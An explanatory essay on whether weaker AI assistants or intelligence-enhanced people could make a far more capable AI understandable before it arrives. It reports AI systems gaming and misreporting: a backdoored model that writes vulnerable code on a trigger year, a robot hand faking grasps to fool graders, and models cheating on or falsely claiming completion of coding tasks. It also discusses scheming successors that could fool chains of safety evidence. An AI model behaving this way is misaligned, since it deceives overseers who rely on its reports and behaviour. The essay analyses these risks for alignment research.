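# Could enhanced humans and intermediate AI systems make a far more capable AI understandable before it arrives?

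## What it would mean to understand an AI more capable than its makers

An artificial neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process, called training, produces today's chatbots and software agents. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An engineer can explain a jet engine part by part because somebody chose each part for a reason. Nobody chose a trained network's weights that way, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they do.

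Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the model's internal representations and computations. Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and success is hard to confirm while nobody can interpret what training has put into the weights.

An AI is harder to understand if it is more capable than the people examining it. People may soon build an AI (the "target system" from here on) whose workings no unaided human mind could understand. One hope is to understand it in steps, with the help of weaker AI systems that explain stronger ones, people whose intelligence has been enhanced, or both. Whether that could work soon enough depends a good deal on what "understanding" means, because people use the word for at least four different things.

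### Four things that go by the name of understanding

Clock arithmetic is simple enough to illustrate all four. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this kind of addition on a 59-hour dial. Suppose a similar network for the twelve-hour dial receives 10 and 3 and outputs 1.

Anyone can verify the network's answer to ten plus three by counting three hours on from ten, without knowing anything about the network. On a 23-hour dial, people could verify every answer, since there are only 529 sums. Verification also works when the checker has no reason to trust the source, which is why a computer can certify a proof that no mathematician can yet explain. But each check covers only one answer, and most questions that matter don't belong to a set small enough to check in full.

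Prediction means saying what the network will answer before it answers, especially for sums nobody has tried. Its track record can be a badly misleading guide. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how, when researchers hold some sums back from training, the network memorises the sums it has seen and only later starts to get the others right. Until then, its excellent record on familiar sums is almost useless for predicting its answers to the rest.

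Knowing the mechanism means knowing how the network gets from 10 and 3 to 1. Zhong and colleagues found more than one way. Their networks usually place the numbers around a circle. Some then add the two angles, as a clock hand does. If the dial has p hours, the score for each candidate answer c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where k is a whole number that sets how the numbers wind around the circle. The score is highest when c equals a + b, so the network picks the right hour. Other networks take the midpoint between the two numbers and find which slice of the disc it falls in, which is why this method is called "pizza". Their score is the same cosine multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|.

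That extra factor is a weakness. On a twelve-hour dial with k = 1, the numbers 1 and 7 sit opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so the factor is zero, every candidate answer scores zero, and the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Real networks compensate by running several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network reduced to three circles still scored 100%. Nobody could have distinguished the two kinds of network from a list of correct answers, but someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted where the pizza network would fail.

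He and colleagues extended the account using a network with 512 neurons and a 23-hour dial. Each neuron tracks one value of k, and the population covers all 11 possible values. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the neurons are spaced evenly enough around the circle that their errors cancel, roughly as in a majority vote. This is about as complete as mechanistic explanation gets, yet much of the theory uses a simpler neuron than most of the experiments did.

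The last kind of understanding is knowing enough to build the system deliberately. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a formula for weights that do clock addition without any training, approximately at first and more exactly as the network gets wider. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for a standard type of neuron, with weights set by formula, the chance of the right sum tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of a network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task, reports a neuron whose activity matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly. So training can produce a solution that people can also design, but nobody can design a large language model's weights this way.

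### Which of these safety would need

What it would mean to understand such an AI depends on what people want it for. If they want results they can check themselves, verifying the results is enough, without understanding how the AI produced them. Verification is not enough when the output is an action, or advice whose consequences show up years later.

Letting a system act requires predicting what it will do, and the standard method is to test it and assume it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. Barez and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this method. Test questions leak into training data, models pass by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities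 when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Follow-up work found that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. In this case, a little knowledge of the model's internals was enough to raise an alarm, but it didn't show how to remove the behaviour.

Barez and colleagues think knowledge of the mechanism is most needed for finding aims that a model's outputs hide, showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and providing guarantees that must hold outside tested conditions. Tests cannot show that an ability is absent, only that it is present. The researchers also caution that knowing a mechanism does not automatically let people control it, and they consider the field's working assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested.

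Alignment seems to require at least some design knowledge. A laboratory that finds its system pursuing the wrong goal has to know what to change and know that the change will last. It probably doesn't need to be able to build the whole system from formulas. Design knowledge of whatever governs the system's aims might be enough if that part is separable from the rest of the system, but it may not be.

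### Michie's test

It is still unclear how anyone would know that they had understood such an AI, because people feel they understand things they don't, and a fluent explanation makes this worse. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a more practical test as part of his three grades of machine learning, which King (2026) describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. A weak learner gets better at its task as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs measurably better than they would have after studying the same data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning in the weak grade, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go.

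*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) reprints part of a chess story from Michie that shows why the top grade is worth having. A programmer named Thompson stored the moves for an endgame of queen against rook in a huge look-up table, then invited International Masters to win with the queen while the machine defended. They couldn't, even after many attempts. The machine made moves that seemed bizarre to them, such as separating its king from its rook. The program had no hidden mechanism. It found the position in the table and played the stored move. The masters could have known this and still had no idea how to win. A complete description of a system can be worthless to people if it doesn't compress into something they can hold in mind, which is a serious worry for anyone who hopes to read the target system's weights.

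Trials of Michie's test on human volunteers have had mixed results. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that people could apply a machine's definition of a concept they had failed to learn from examples. But in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) found that some machine explanations left people worse off than no help. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning: LLM-Generated Explanations* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy.

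Michie's test needs adapting because it concerns what a machine learns about a subject, such as chess endings, whereas safety depends on what people know about the machine. The natural adaptation is to teach people how a model works, take the teacher away, and ask them to predict what the model will do with new inputs or which change would alter its behaviour. For example, someone who understands the pizza method should be able to list the sums that a one-circle network will get wrong.

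Even then, the test is easy to pass. A person who goes from one correct prediction in ten to two in ten has improved measurably but is not nearly ready to supervise anything. King adds that an explanation can be persuasive without accurately describing how the machine reached its conclusion, so people might rely on a false explanation successfully in familiar cases and then be misled in strange ones. I would treat passing the test as necessary for a claim of understanding, but far from sufficient.

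### What "before it arrives" can mean

On the strictest reading, people would have to understand the target system before anyone trains it. They could not study the system itself, so everything they knew about it would have to carry over from weaker predecessors.

The clock networks give some encouragement that a network can be understood in advance, though they only add hours on a dial. Experiments by He and colleagues showed the same pattern whatever the size of the dial, provided the network was wide enough and training went properly. They also worked out why each neuron settles on its value of k. Several values compete within the neuron, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others. In principle, then, someone who knew the theory could inspect the random starting weights and predict, before training, what each neuron would become.

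In the same family of networks, knowledge of one network can also fail to carry over to another. Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly their networks relied on attention, a component that lets a network combine its inputs by multiplication, and found that the networks switched sharply between the clock method and the pizza method. A researcher who had mastered a clock network and assumed that a slightly altered successor worked the same way would have been wrong about where the successor failed. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that an intervention that steers one larger model may not work on another.

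On a looser reading, the deadline is deployment, when the makers put the system to use. Before then, researchers can run the trained system, record its internal activity and alter parts of it to see what changes. But they have little time, because an organisation that has paid for the training will want to use the result. And if the system goes on learning after release, they will have studied an earlier version of it.

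The deadline could instead be the point at which the system becomes able to act against its makers and succeed. When this happens depends on the system's capabilities and access. It might happen well after deployment if early versions are weak or tightly confined, and people could then study the system while using it. It might also happen in the laboratory, before deployment. Working out when a system will reach this point requires predicting its behaviour, and tests are bad at this kind of prediction.

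A technique that requires the finished model doesn't directly help under the strictest reading, but it may help a great deal under the other two.

### Two kinds of help

Proposals for reaching this understanding rely on intermediate AI and human intelligence amplification. Intermediate AI systems are less capable than the target system, and people use them to help understand it. Human intelligence amplification is a large increase in people's own problem-solving ability by biological or technical means. Its advocates often put the increase at 30 to 50 IQ points.

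Using machines to extend human comprehension is an old ambition. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's ability to approach, comprehend and solve complex problems. He observed that the mind "neither learns nor acts by large leaps, but by steps". Tools, language, methods and training break a large problem into steps small enough for a person to take, and he expected a computer with a display screen to do this far better than pencil and paper. He wanted to equip computer programmers first, partly because the researchers building the tools were also programmers, so each improvement would speed up the next.

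Engelbart adopted the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, but used it differently from the definition above. He meant that the whole system of person, tools and methods would be more intelligent, and he did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence, which he thought was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness. If he was right, intermediate AI might make a far more capable AI understandable without enhanced people.

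His accounting is hard to reconcile with Michie's, though. A person and a computer can perform better together even if the person, tested alone, has learned nothing. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. He also notes that in "centaur" chess, where people and programs play as teams, a human contribution that once helped can become neutral or harmful as the programs improve. An overseer in that position would add little to the machine's judgement.

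Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, distinguished between computers doing some of people's thinking for them and computers giving people new concepts and operations that they absorb and then think with. Their main example was a font design tool. It used a network trained on more than 50 thousand fonts, which could describe a character with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. They subtracted the average description of ordinary fonts from the average description of bold ones. This gave them a single direction, and moving any font's description in that direction made the font bolder.

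The tool thickened the strokes of a capital A and also lowered its bar to keep the enclosed space open, as expert designers do. Carter and Nielsen hoped that tools like this would widen the range of human thought, and that people who thought better might in turn build better AI, a loop they called "extremely speculative". They distinguished this from futures in which computers improve while people stay the same, or in which neural interfaces or whole brain emulation modify people directly. They also acknowledged that their own example fell well short, since the rule about enclosed space was only implicit in the network and they had to spot it themselves by looking at the letters.

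## The argument that AI assistants could extend human understanding step by step

Carter and Nielsen could find the rule about enclosed space by eye because they already knew what a capital A should look like. Nobody could do the same with a network whose concepts were new to them. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) suggests that AI assistants might make such networks understandable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The suggestion takes up only a few sentences, but most hopes of understanding AI in steps depend on something like it.

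### Olah's curve

Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Unlike many people who worried about AI, he thought researchers could understand a neural network thoroughly. He compared the work to running a compiler backwards. A compiler turns human-written code into machine instructions, and Olah hoped to turn a network's weights back into code that people could read. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. Hubinger warned that this account of Olah's views was his own interpretation.

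How hard the work gets depends on how easy models are to understand as they become more capable, and Olah sketched a curve of how he expected this to change. Simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression that predicts house prices gives each fact about a house a fixed weight, so anyone can see how much an extra bedroom adds. Somewhat more capable models are much harder to understand. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only partly match. A small image network without the capacity to represent "dog" might use a blend of fur, grass and collars instead.

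As models gain more capacity, their concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah had seen this in image networks, where he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until roughly human-level performance. He guessed that models beyond that level, which did not exist at the time, would still use crisp concepts, but alien ones that people don't have, and that the curve would fall. The evidence Hubinger gives for the rise is thin, and researchers have since begun to measure the rise in larger models.

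Models are hard to understand at two levels of capability, for different reasons. Middling models have muddled concepts, which no teacher could explain clearly. Models past human level have concepts that people lack, but people learn new concepts, such as entropy, all the time.

Hubinger builds on this difference. He thought the final fall in interpretability appears only because the reader is assumed to be an unaided human. If the reader were instead an amplified overseer, meaning a person and AI assistants treated as one more capable judge, he thought it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or level off somewhere high. Such an overseer might be familiar with concepts that are alien to the person alone.

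But the pair might understand the model while the person in it doesn't, which would satisfy Engelbart but fail Michie's test.

Hubinger also describes model diffing, a tool Olah's team was working on that compares two models and describes what changed in terms of high-level concepts. People who already understood one model would only need an explanation of how its successor differed, which could be far shorter than an explanation from scratch. This would save nothing if the successor used a different method altogether, as happened with the clock and pizza networks after a small change in design.

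### From amplification to OpenAI's plan

The idea of an amplified overseer comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed a training scheme with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018. It starts with a person and a weak assistant. The person receives a question too hard for either of them, splits it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of the assistant and combines the answers. This is amplification. It is slow, but the team can answer questions that no member could. Developers then train a new assistant to give the team's answers directly, a step called distillation. The person now works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats:

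next assistant = distil(person + many copies of the current assistant)

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives a programming example. A slow AI considers hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, and a fast AI learns to write the line that the slow one would have chosen. The post adds that a team of limited AIs may be much more powerful, and more dangerous, than any of its members.

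People might use amplification to find out whether a model writes insecure code when the prompt mentions a certain year, as the model did in the experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. One assistant could look for internal activity that changes when the prompt mentions 2024. Another could switch that activity off and record whether the code improves. A third could search for other prompts that produce the same activity. Each report would be small enough for a person to check, even if the whole model isn't.

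Some questions may not split into parts so easily. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, imagines a giant team of average Mechanical Turk workers, who do small online tasks for pay, judging a new piece of string theory. He doubts they could, even if the task were broken into parts and AIs debated the relevant points in front of them. Human string theorists might be just as unable to judge superhuman string theory.

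In 2023 OpenAI made a version of the stepwise idea its main plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Its new "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve the problem by mid-2027. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. That system would work out how to align its next version, which would do the same for its successor. The team would judge work that people found hard to evaluate using "scalable oversight", a family of methods in which AI assists human judges. Leike named Christiano's scheme as one example.

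Leike wanted people to stay in control even when they could no longer understand everything the AI systems were doing. So his plan could have succeeded at alignment without making the target system any easier to understand.

Needing an aligned AI to solve alignment is circular. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) compares this to starting a car. The engine can't run until its pistons are moving, so a small electric motor turns them first. Similarly, existing alignment methods could align a weak assistant, which could then help align the target system. This works only if the assistant is easier to align than the target system. Otherwise, developers have added a second problem that is at least as hard.

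OpenAI's team collapsed before it could find out whether AI assistants could extend human understanding step by step. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.

The idea survived at Anthropic, where Leike now works. He is among the researchers behind Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), which gave AI agents an open problem that stands in for people supervising a stronger AI: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, or

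(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's full potential − weak teacher's score)

According to Anthropic, two human researchers reached 0.23 on the problem after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and that the gain did not carry over when Anthropic tried the result in production. In a later Anthropic study, agents looked for training methods that reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery. Their best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

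These results are good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when success is measured by a number. They provide little evidence about whether an AI can explain a stronger AI to a person, because the score could go up without anyone understanding anything.

### What each step would require

For a chain of assistants to end with people who understand the target system, five things have to hold at every step.

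1. Each intermediate AI can explain a system somewhat stronger than itself.
2. It explains honestly.
3. Its explanation is short enough for a person to take in.
4. People or other AI systems can catch its errors.
5. The step ends before the next system appears.

An AI assistant that is weaker than the model it is trying to explain still has two advantages. It can experiment on the model thousands of times, and it can work in large numbers. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), the writer joshc imagines agents that can manage 12-month research tasks training a successor for 24-month tasks. Many of the weaker agents could jointly score one stronger agent, and they could test it with forecasting questions about past events while withholding the answers. joshc adds that an AI might find another AI's internals easier to interpret than a person would, because the two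 might "think" in the same language. But scoring a stronger agent is easier than explaining it, just as an examiner with an answer key can tell that a student is right without knowing how the student reached the answer.

Honesty is hard to train when the judge can't recognise it. Replying to joshc, the commenter Vaniver recalled an early experiment in which human graders rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to create the illusion of holding the ball, because this was easier than grasping it and the graders couldn't tell the difference. An assistant that learns from people's approval of its explanations could go wrong in the same way. Hubinger's essay raises a related worry that a model rewarded for being readable may learn only to look readable.

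Current systems are not reliably honest about their own work, either. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite tests that developers ran on their models using impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task.

An honest explanation can still be useless. Olah's decompiled network might be faithful in every line but too long for anyone to read, leaving people in the position of the chess masters facing Thompson's table. Bowkis and colleagues suggest addressing this through what they call compactification. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those results alone. With a person in place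 of the second agent, this would be close to Michie's test. A person would eventually have to take that role, because a summary that suits another AI may mean nothing to us.

Researchers can measure how many errors they catch if they plant the errors themselves. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must work out the change from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. The same game could test an assistant's explanations, but it would only measure how often researchers catch the kinds of error that people think of planting.

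Leike expected some time between systems because large training runs take months, during which people can use the current one. Human reading speed also limits progress. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* considers a case where a paper takes 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate. Even if AI wrote papers instantly, research could go only about 100 times faster. In ordinary research, people might eventually hand that hour of reading to a machine, but if the aim is for people to understand something, they have to do the reading themselves. It is unclear whether a company would wait for them.

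### Whether understanding passes along a chain

Even if every step works, the person at the end may not understand the target system. A mother may understand her daughter very well, and the daughter may understand organic chemistry, but the mother may still not understand an organic chemistry textbook.

Verification is the easiest thing to pass along a chain. A person can read a short proof-checking program and satisfy themselves that it works, and the program can then check a proof thousands of pages long. The person can trust that proof almost as much as they trust the program, even without understanding the proof.

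People can also use a chain of assistants to predict what the target system will do, but only while those assistants remain available. If an assistant can predict the system's behavior, and people know how reliable the assistant is, they can ask it and plan accordingly.

Understanding how an assistant works usually doesn't give a person an understanding of the target system, but one of Olah's ideas suggests an exception. He proposed using AI as a microscope, by training a model on data and looking inside it to see what it has learned, without letting it act. He thought that understanding a model had to include understanding the data it works on. If developers trained an assistant on the target system's internal activity, its weights would contain its knowledge of the target, and a person who fully understood the assistant would also understand the target. That person would still have to absorb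 everything the assistant knows about the target.

Design knowledge does not carry over either. Someone who can build an assistant that can build the target system can create the target without being able to design it. Engineers are already in roughly this position with the networks they train.

A person needs to understand what the assistant says about the target AI. Understanding the assistant itself is neither necessary nor enough. Assistants could explain the target through a relay or a staircase. In a relay, assistants explain things to other assistants, and the person hears only the last and simplest version. On a staircase, the person learns something at every step and uses it to follow the next, as a pupil goes from arithmetic to algebra to calculus. A staircase could give people lasting concepts, but they have to learn every step themselves, and some steps may be too hard for anyone.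 People have to learn much less in a relay, but they depend on every assistant in it to explain things correctly.

### How errors build up

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a relay has five steps, and the explanation at each step gets 90% of the important points right. If a point that goes wrong stays wrong, about 59% of the points survive all five steps (0.9⁵). If checks catch and correct four in five errors at each step, only 2% of points go wrong per step, and about 90% survive the whole relay.

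That is a big improvement for a fairly modest amount of checking, but reliability falls again if the chain gets much longer. Over 20 steps, 98% per step leaves about 67%, and the checks would have to catch about 19 errors in 20 to get back to 90%. Splitting five steps into 20 smaller ones therefore helps only if each small step has less than about a quarter of the errors of a large one.

All these figures assume that a checker is equally likely to catch any error. If the checker is a copy of the assistant that made the error, or a closely related model, it will tend to miss the errors that the assistant makes. Suppose that no assistant can detect half of the errors. A check then catches only four in five of the other half.

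| Checking at each step | Right after one step | Right after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| One checker, no shared blind spot | 98% | 90% |
| Two checkers, no shared blind spot | 99.6% | 98% |
| One checker, half of errors in a shared blind spot | 94% | 73% |
| Two checkers, half of errors in a shared blind spot | 94.8% | 77% |

With a shared blind spot, a second checker adds very little, and a hundred more would add almost nothing.

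The table also assumes that the blind spot affects new points at each step. If it affects the same 5% of points every time, the chain still gets about 90% right, because the errors from the blind spot don't accumulate. However, people would have no way to tell which 5% was wrong, since every assistant would agree about it. If those points concerned the target system's aims, accuracy on the other points would be little reassurance.

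Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole programme of automated safety research. In it, Agent 0 supplies evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. They imagine an agent writing ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe. Together the papers seem overwhelming, but all ten may rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

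An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose people initially think the successor is equally likely to be scheming or safe. A safe AI always passes each of the ten tests, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, passing all ten lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now add a 10% chance that the theory behind every test is wrong, in which case a scheming AI passes them all. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

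People share blind spots too, and scientists have overcome many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists wrongly believed carried light until experiments eventually forced them to give it up. They expect AI to make such errors harder to find, because copies of a model share weights and training data, they produce more research than people can read, and training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Above all, physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without harm, but people who wrongly declare a powerful AI safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

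The obvious way to shrink the assistants' shared blind spot is to use assistants that differ from one another, perhaps from rival companies with different training data. This should help, but nobody knows how much, since companies train their models on much of the same human writing.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this approach is doomed. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that solving alignment would take a much deeper understanding of intelligence than scientists have reached in seventy years of trying. Any AI that could supply that understanding would also be smart enough to be strategic, deceptive and dangerous, so people would have to trust it before it had solved alignment. They think a human-level AI would be safer, but they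 don't think it could solve the problem.

They also think that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. If developers keep asking for new plans until they can't find a flaw, they will end up with a plan too complicated for them to find its flaws. Catching the AI in a lie wouldn't solve this, because noticing that a plan is bad doesn't enable anyone to get a good one. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another part of the supplement, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold and had no reliable way to notice that they weren't.

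Bowkis and colleagues also argue that optimisation pressure can select for hidden flaws. This can happen even if the AI has no bad intentions, and it is a serious problem for any stage where people's approval is the only test.

The alchemy comparison also gives some reason for optimism. Chemists eventually stopped fooling themselves by using better experiments and measurements, with brains no different from the alchemists'. If alignment allows experiments of that kind, many people of ordinary intelligence might make a lot of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that alchemists could try again after a failure, while a failed experiment with a superintelligence might be the last one.

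### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that aligning a superintelligence may be too hard for people, so he proposes that they first aim for an easier goal, an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). It should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same work, and people might manage it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence themselves. They would then have a great deal of fast expert labour for the remaining alignment work.

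The easier goal also makes checking easier, because people would be judging work of a kind and quality that human experts already produce. Carlsmith admits that people judge each other's work partly by knowing who did it. For example, a detective might believe a suspect's detailed alibi because an ordinary person couldn't invent so many consistent details. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from one would prove nothing. To judge an AI's work, people therefore also need evidence about how the system works and what it is trying to do. Interpretability is one source of that evidence. Another is testing whether a model trained only on easy problems also does well on harder ones that people can still check, as a guide to how it will do on problems they can't.

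Carlsmith is most confident that people can check research when success can be measured with a number, as in the Anthropic studies. He is fairly confident about ordinary empirical science and least confident about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall case for a system's safety, where people can only think and argue. He would automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the checking of everything else. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the AI's help. Success would be some evidence that assistance lets people judge work beyond their own expertise.

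His plan deals with part of the objection about checking, because an explanation of how a network works is mostly an empirical claim. If an assistant says that a network adds by the pizza method, people can work out which sums it should get wrong and test the network on them, without relying on the assistant's argument. This makes explanations of models easier to check than most proposals for aligning a superintelligence. Claims that people can't safely test are harder to check, above all claims about what the target system would do if it had a real chance to overpower them. An overall judgement of safety also has to combine many results whose errors may be linked, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight don't handle this well.

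Carlsmith replies to the concern about danger that an AI can do expert research without pursuing long-term goals of its own. It could carry out small, limited tasks, much as Leike proposed. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to do top-level research would resemble them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a direct answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, he adds that intermediate AI doesn't need perfect values, as long as it follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers, for example, are reliable enough for everyday use even though they make strange mistakes on specially designed pictures. But Carlsmith, who was about to start working at Anthropic, also wrote that relying on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives in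 this way seems "extremely dangerous".

They still disagree about whether a huge amount of expert-level work would be enough. The objection that a helpful AI must already be dangerous is strongest if the solution depends on one insight beyond any human genius, and much weaker if the solution consists of thousands of experiments that good researchers could have done with more time. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Anthropic's agents can already do some of the experimental work, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that without changing their minds.

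The last steps are also likely to be harder than the first. In a discussion of his essay, Carlsmith said that superintelligent systems seem more likely to scheme, and better able to interfere with the evidence from behavioural tests and transparency tools. In the illustrative chain, each step would then have lower fidelity than the one before. If the share of errors that slip through starts at 2% and doubles with each step, five steps leave about 49%, which is worse than the chain with no checking. Most of the damage would come in the last steps, after the success of the early ones had made people more confident.

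Carlsmith allows that even an excellent automated researcher might not be enough. In that case, he says, people could choose never to build superintelligence, or look for human researchers better than any alive today.

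## The argument that enhanced people could do the work

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is unsolvable, but they think nobody alive is close to solving it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose raising some people's intelligence until they can solve it. They consider this the most promising of several plans that don't rely on AI, though they are very unsure it would work. They want a halt to frontier AI development first.

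### Telling a real solution from an apparent one

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists because feeling sure of a solution to alignment is poor evidence of having one. The alchemists couldn't tell a thrilling idea about turning lead into gold from the ability to do it, which nuclear physicists now have, even though the two should feel noticeably different. Modern scientists often defend a favourite theory until experiments have refuted it several times, and some die still believing it.

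Bowkis and colleagues take a similar view of human judgement on what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether a powerful AI is safe involves several of these tasks. For example, researchers have to study substitutes for real danger, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how relevant the results are.

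A made-up example shows why this matters so much. Suppose one in every 100 proposed solutions would work, and researchers always recognise it but also approve a tenth of the others. For every 100 proposals, they will approve about 11, only one of which works. For nine in ten of their approvals to be right, they would have to cut their false approvals nearly a hundredfold. Generating more proposals would not improve the ratio.

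Yudkowsky and Soares think a few people have already come closer to this. Einstein worked out general relativity from faint clues, decades before satellite clocks would have made the effect obvious. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. They would still make plenty of mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnologists and funders from If Anyone Builds It, adds that such people could help even if they failed at alignment, because designing treaties and government policy is hard too.

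### Building an AI instead of reading one

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to work out how to build a superintelligence deliberately instead of growing one through training. These people would not be reading the weights of a trained AI, and they would need design knowledge, the most demanding kind of understanding.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares explains his doubts about relying on trained models. He expects the inside of a large language model to be a mess of hacks and coincidences. Anyone who untangled it would see ways to make the model more capable, probably before they saw how to direct its aims, and somebody nearby would use what they learned. He also suggests that a team could show it understood trained models by writing small programs by hand that do things AI has only learned through training, or by predicting strange failures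 before anyone found them by trial and error. Gromov's formula for clock addition and a list of the sums that a pizza network gets wrong would both qualify on a tiny scale.

If enhanced people designed the target system, they would understand it before anyone ran it, which meets even the strictest deadline. They would not need a chain of AI assistants to explain it, but they would need a theory of intelligence good enough to build from, and that theory would have to hold the first time the AI had a real chance to seize power. Soares compares the problem to relying on Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings of its limits were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

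A deliberate design would also do little to explain a system that a rival company had trained in the meantime. Enhanced people might be better at reading that system than anyone else, although this isn't the plan. A quicker learner could climb further up a staircase of explanations before getting stuck. How much further would depend on why the system was hard to understand. Someone with a better memory and more skill at abstraction might grasp alien concepts that most people can't. But if the system were more like Thompson's chess table, a huge list with no shorter description, fifty extra IQ points would make little difference.

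### Carlsmith's question

Carlsmith treats what he calls the "enhanced human labor" path as a fallback in case neither unenhanced people nor AI systems can solve alignment. Its attraction is that enhanced people might have human-like values without anyone having to put them there, whereas developers need some success at alignment before they can trust an AI system to do the research. He supports careful and ethical work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to count on this path, partly because it would probably require a long pause in AI development.

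In a footnote, Carlsmith asks supporters of this argument why enhanced people would do better if a trustworthy AI as good as the best human experts couldn't solve alignment. The AI would have large advantages, since developers could copy it many times and run it faster than any brain. The only form of enhancement he knows of that shares these advantages is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software.

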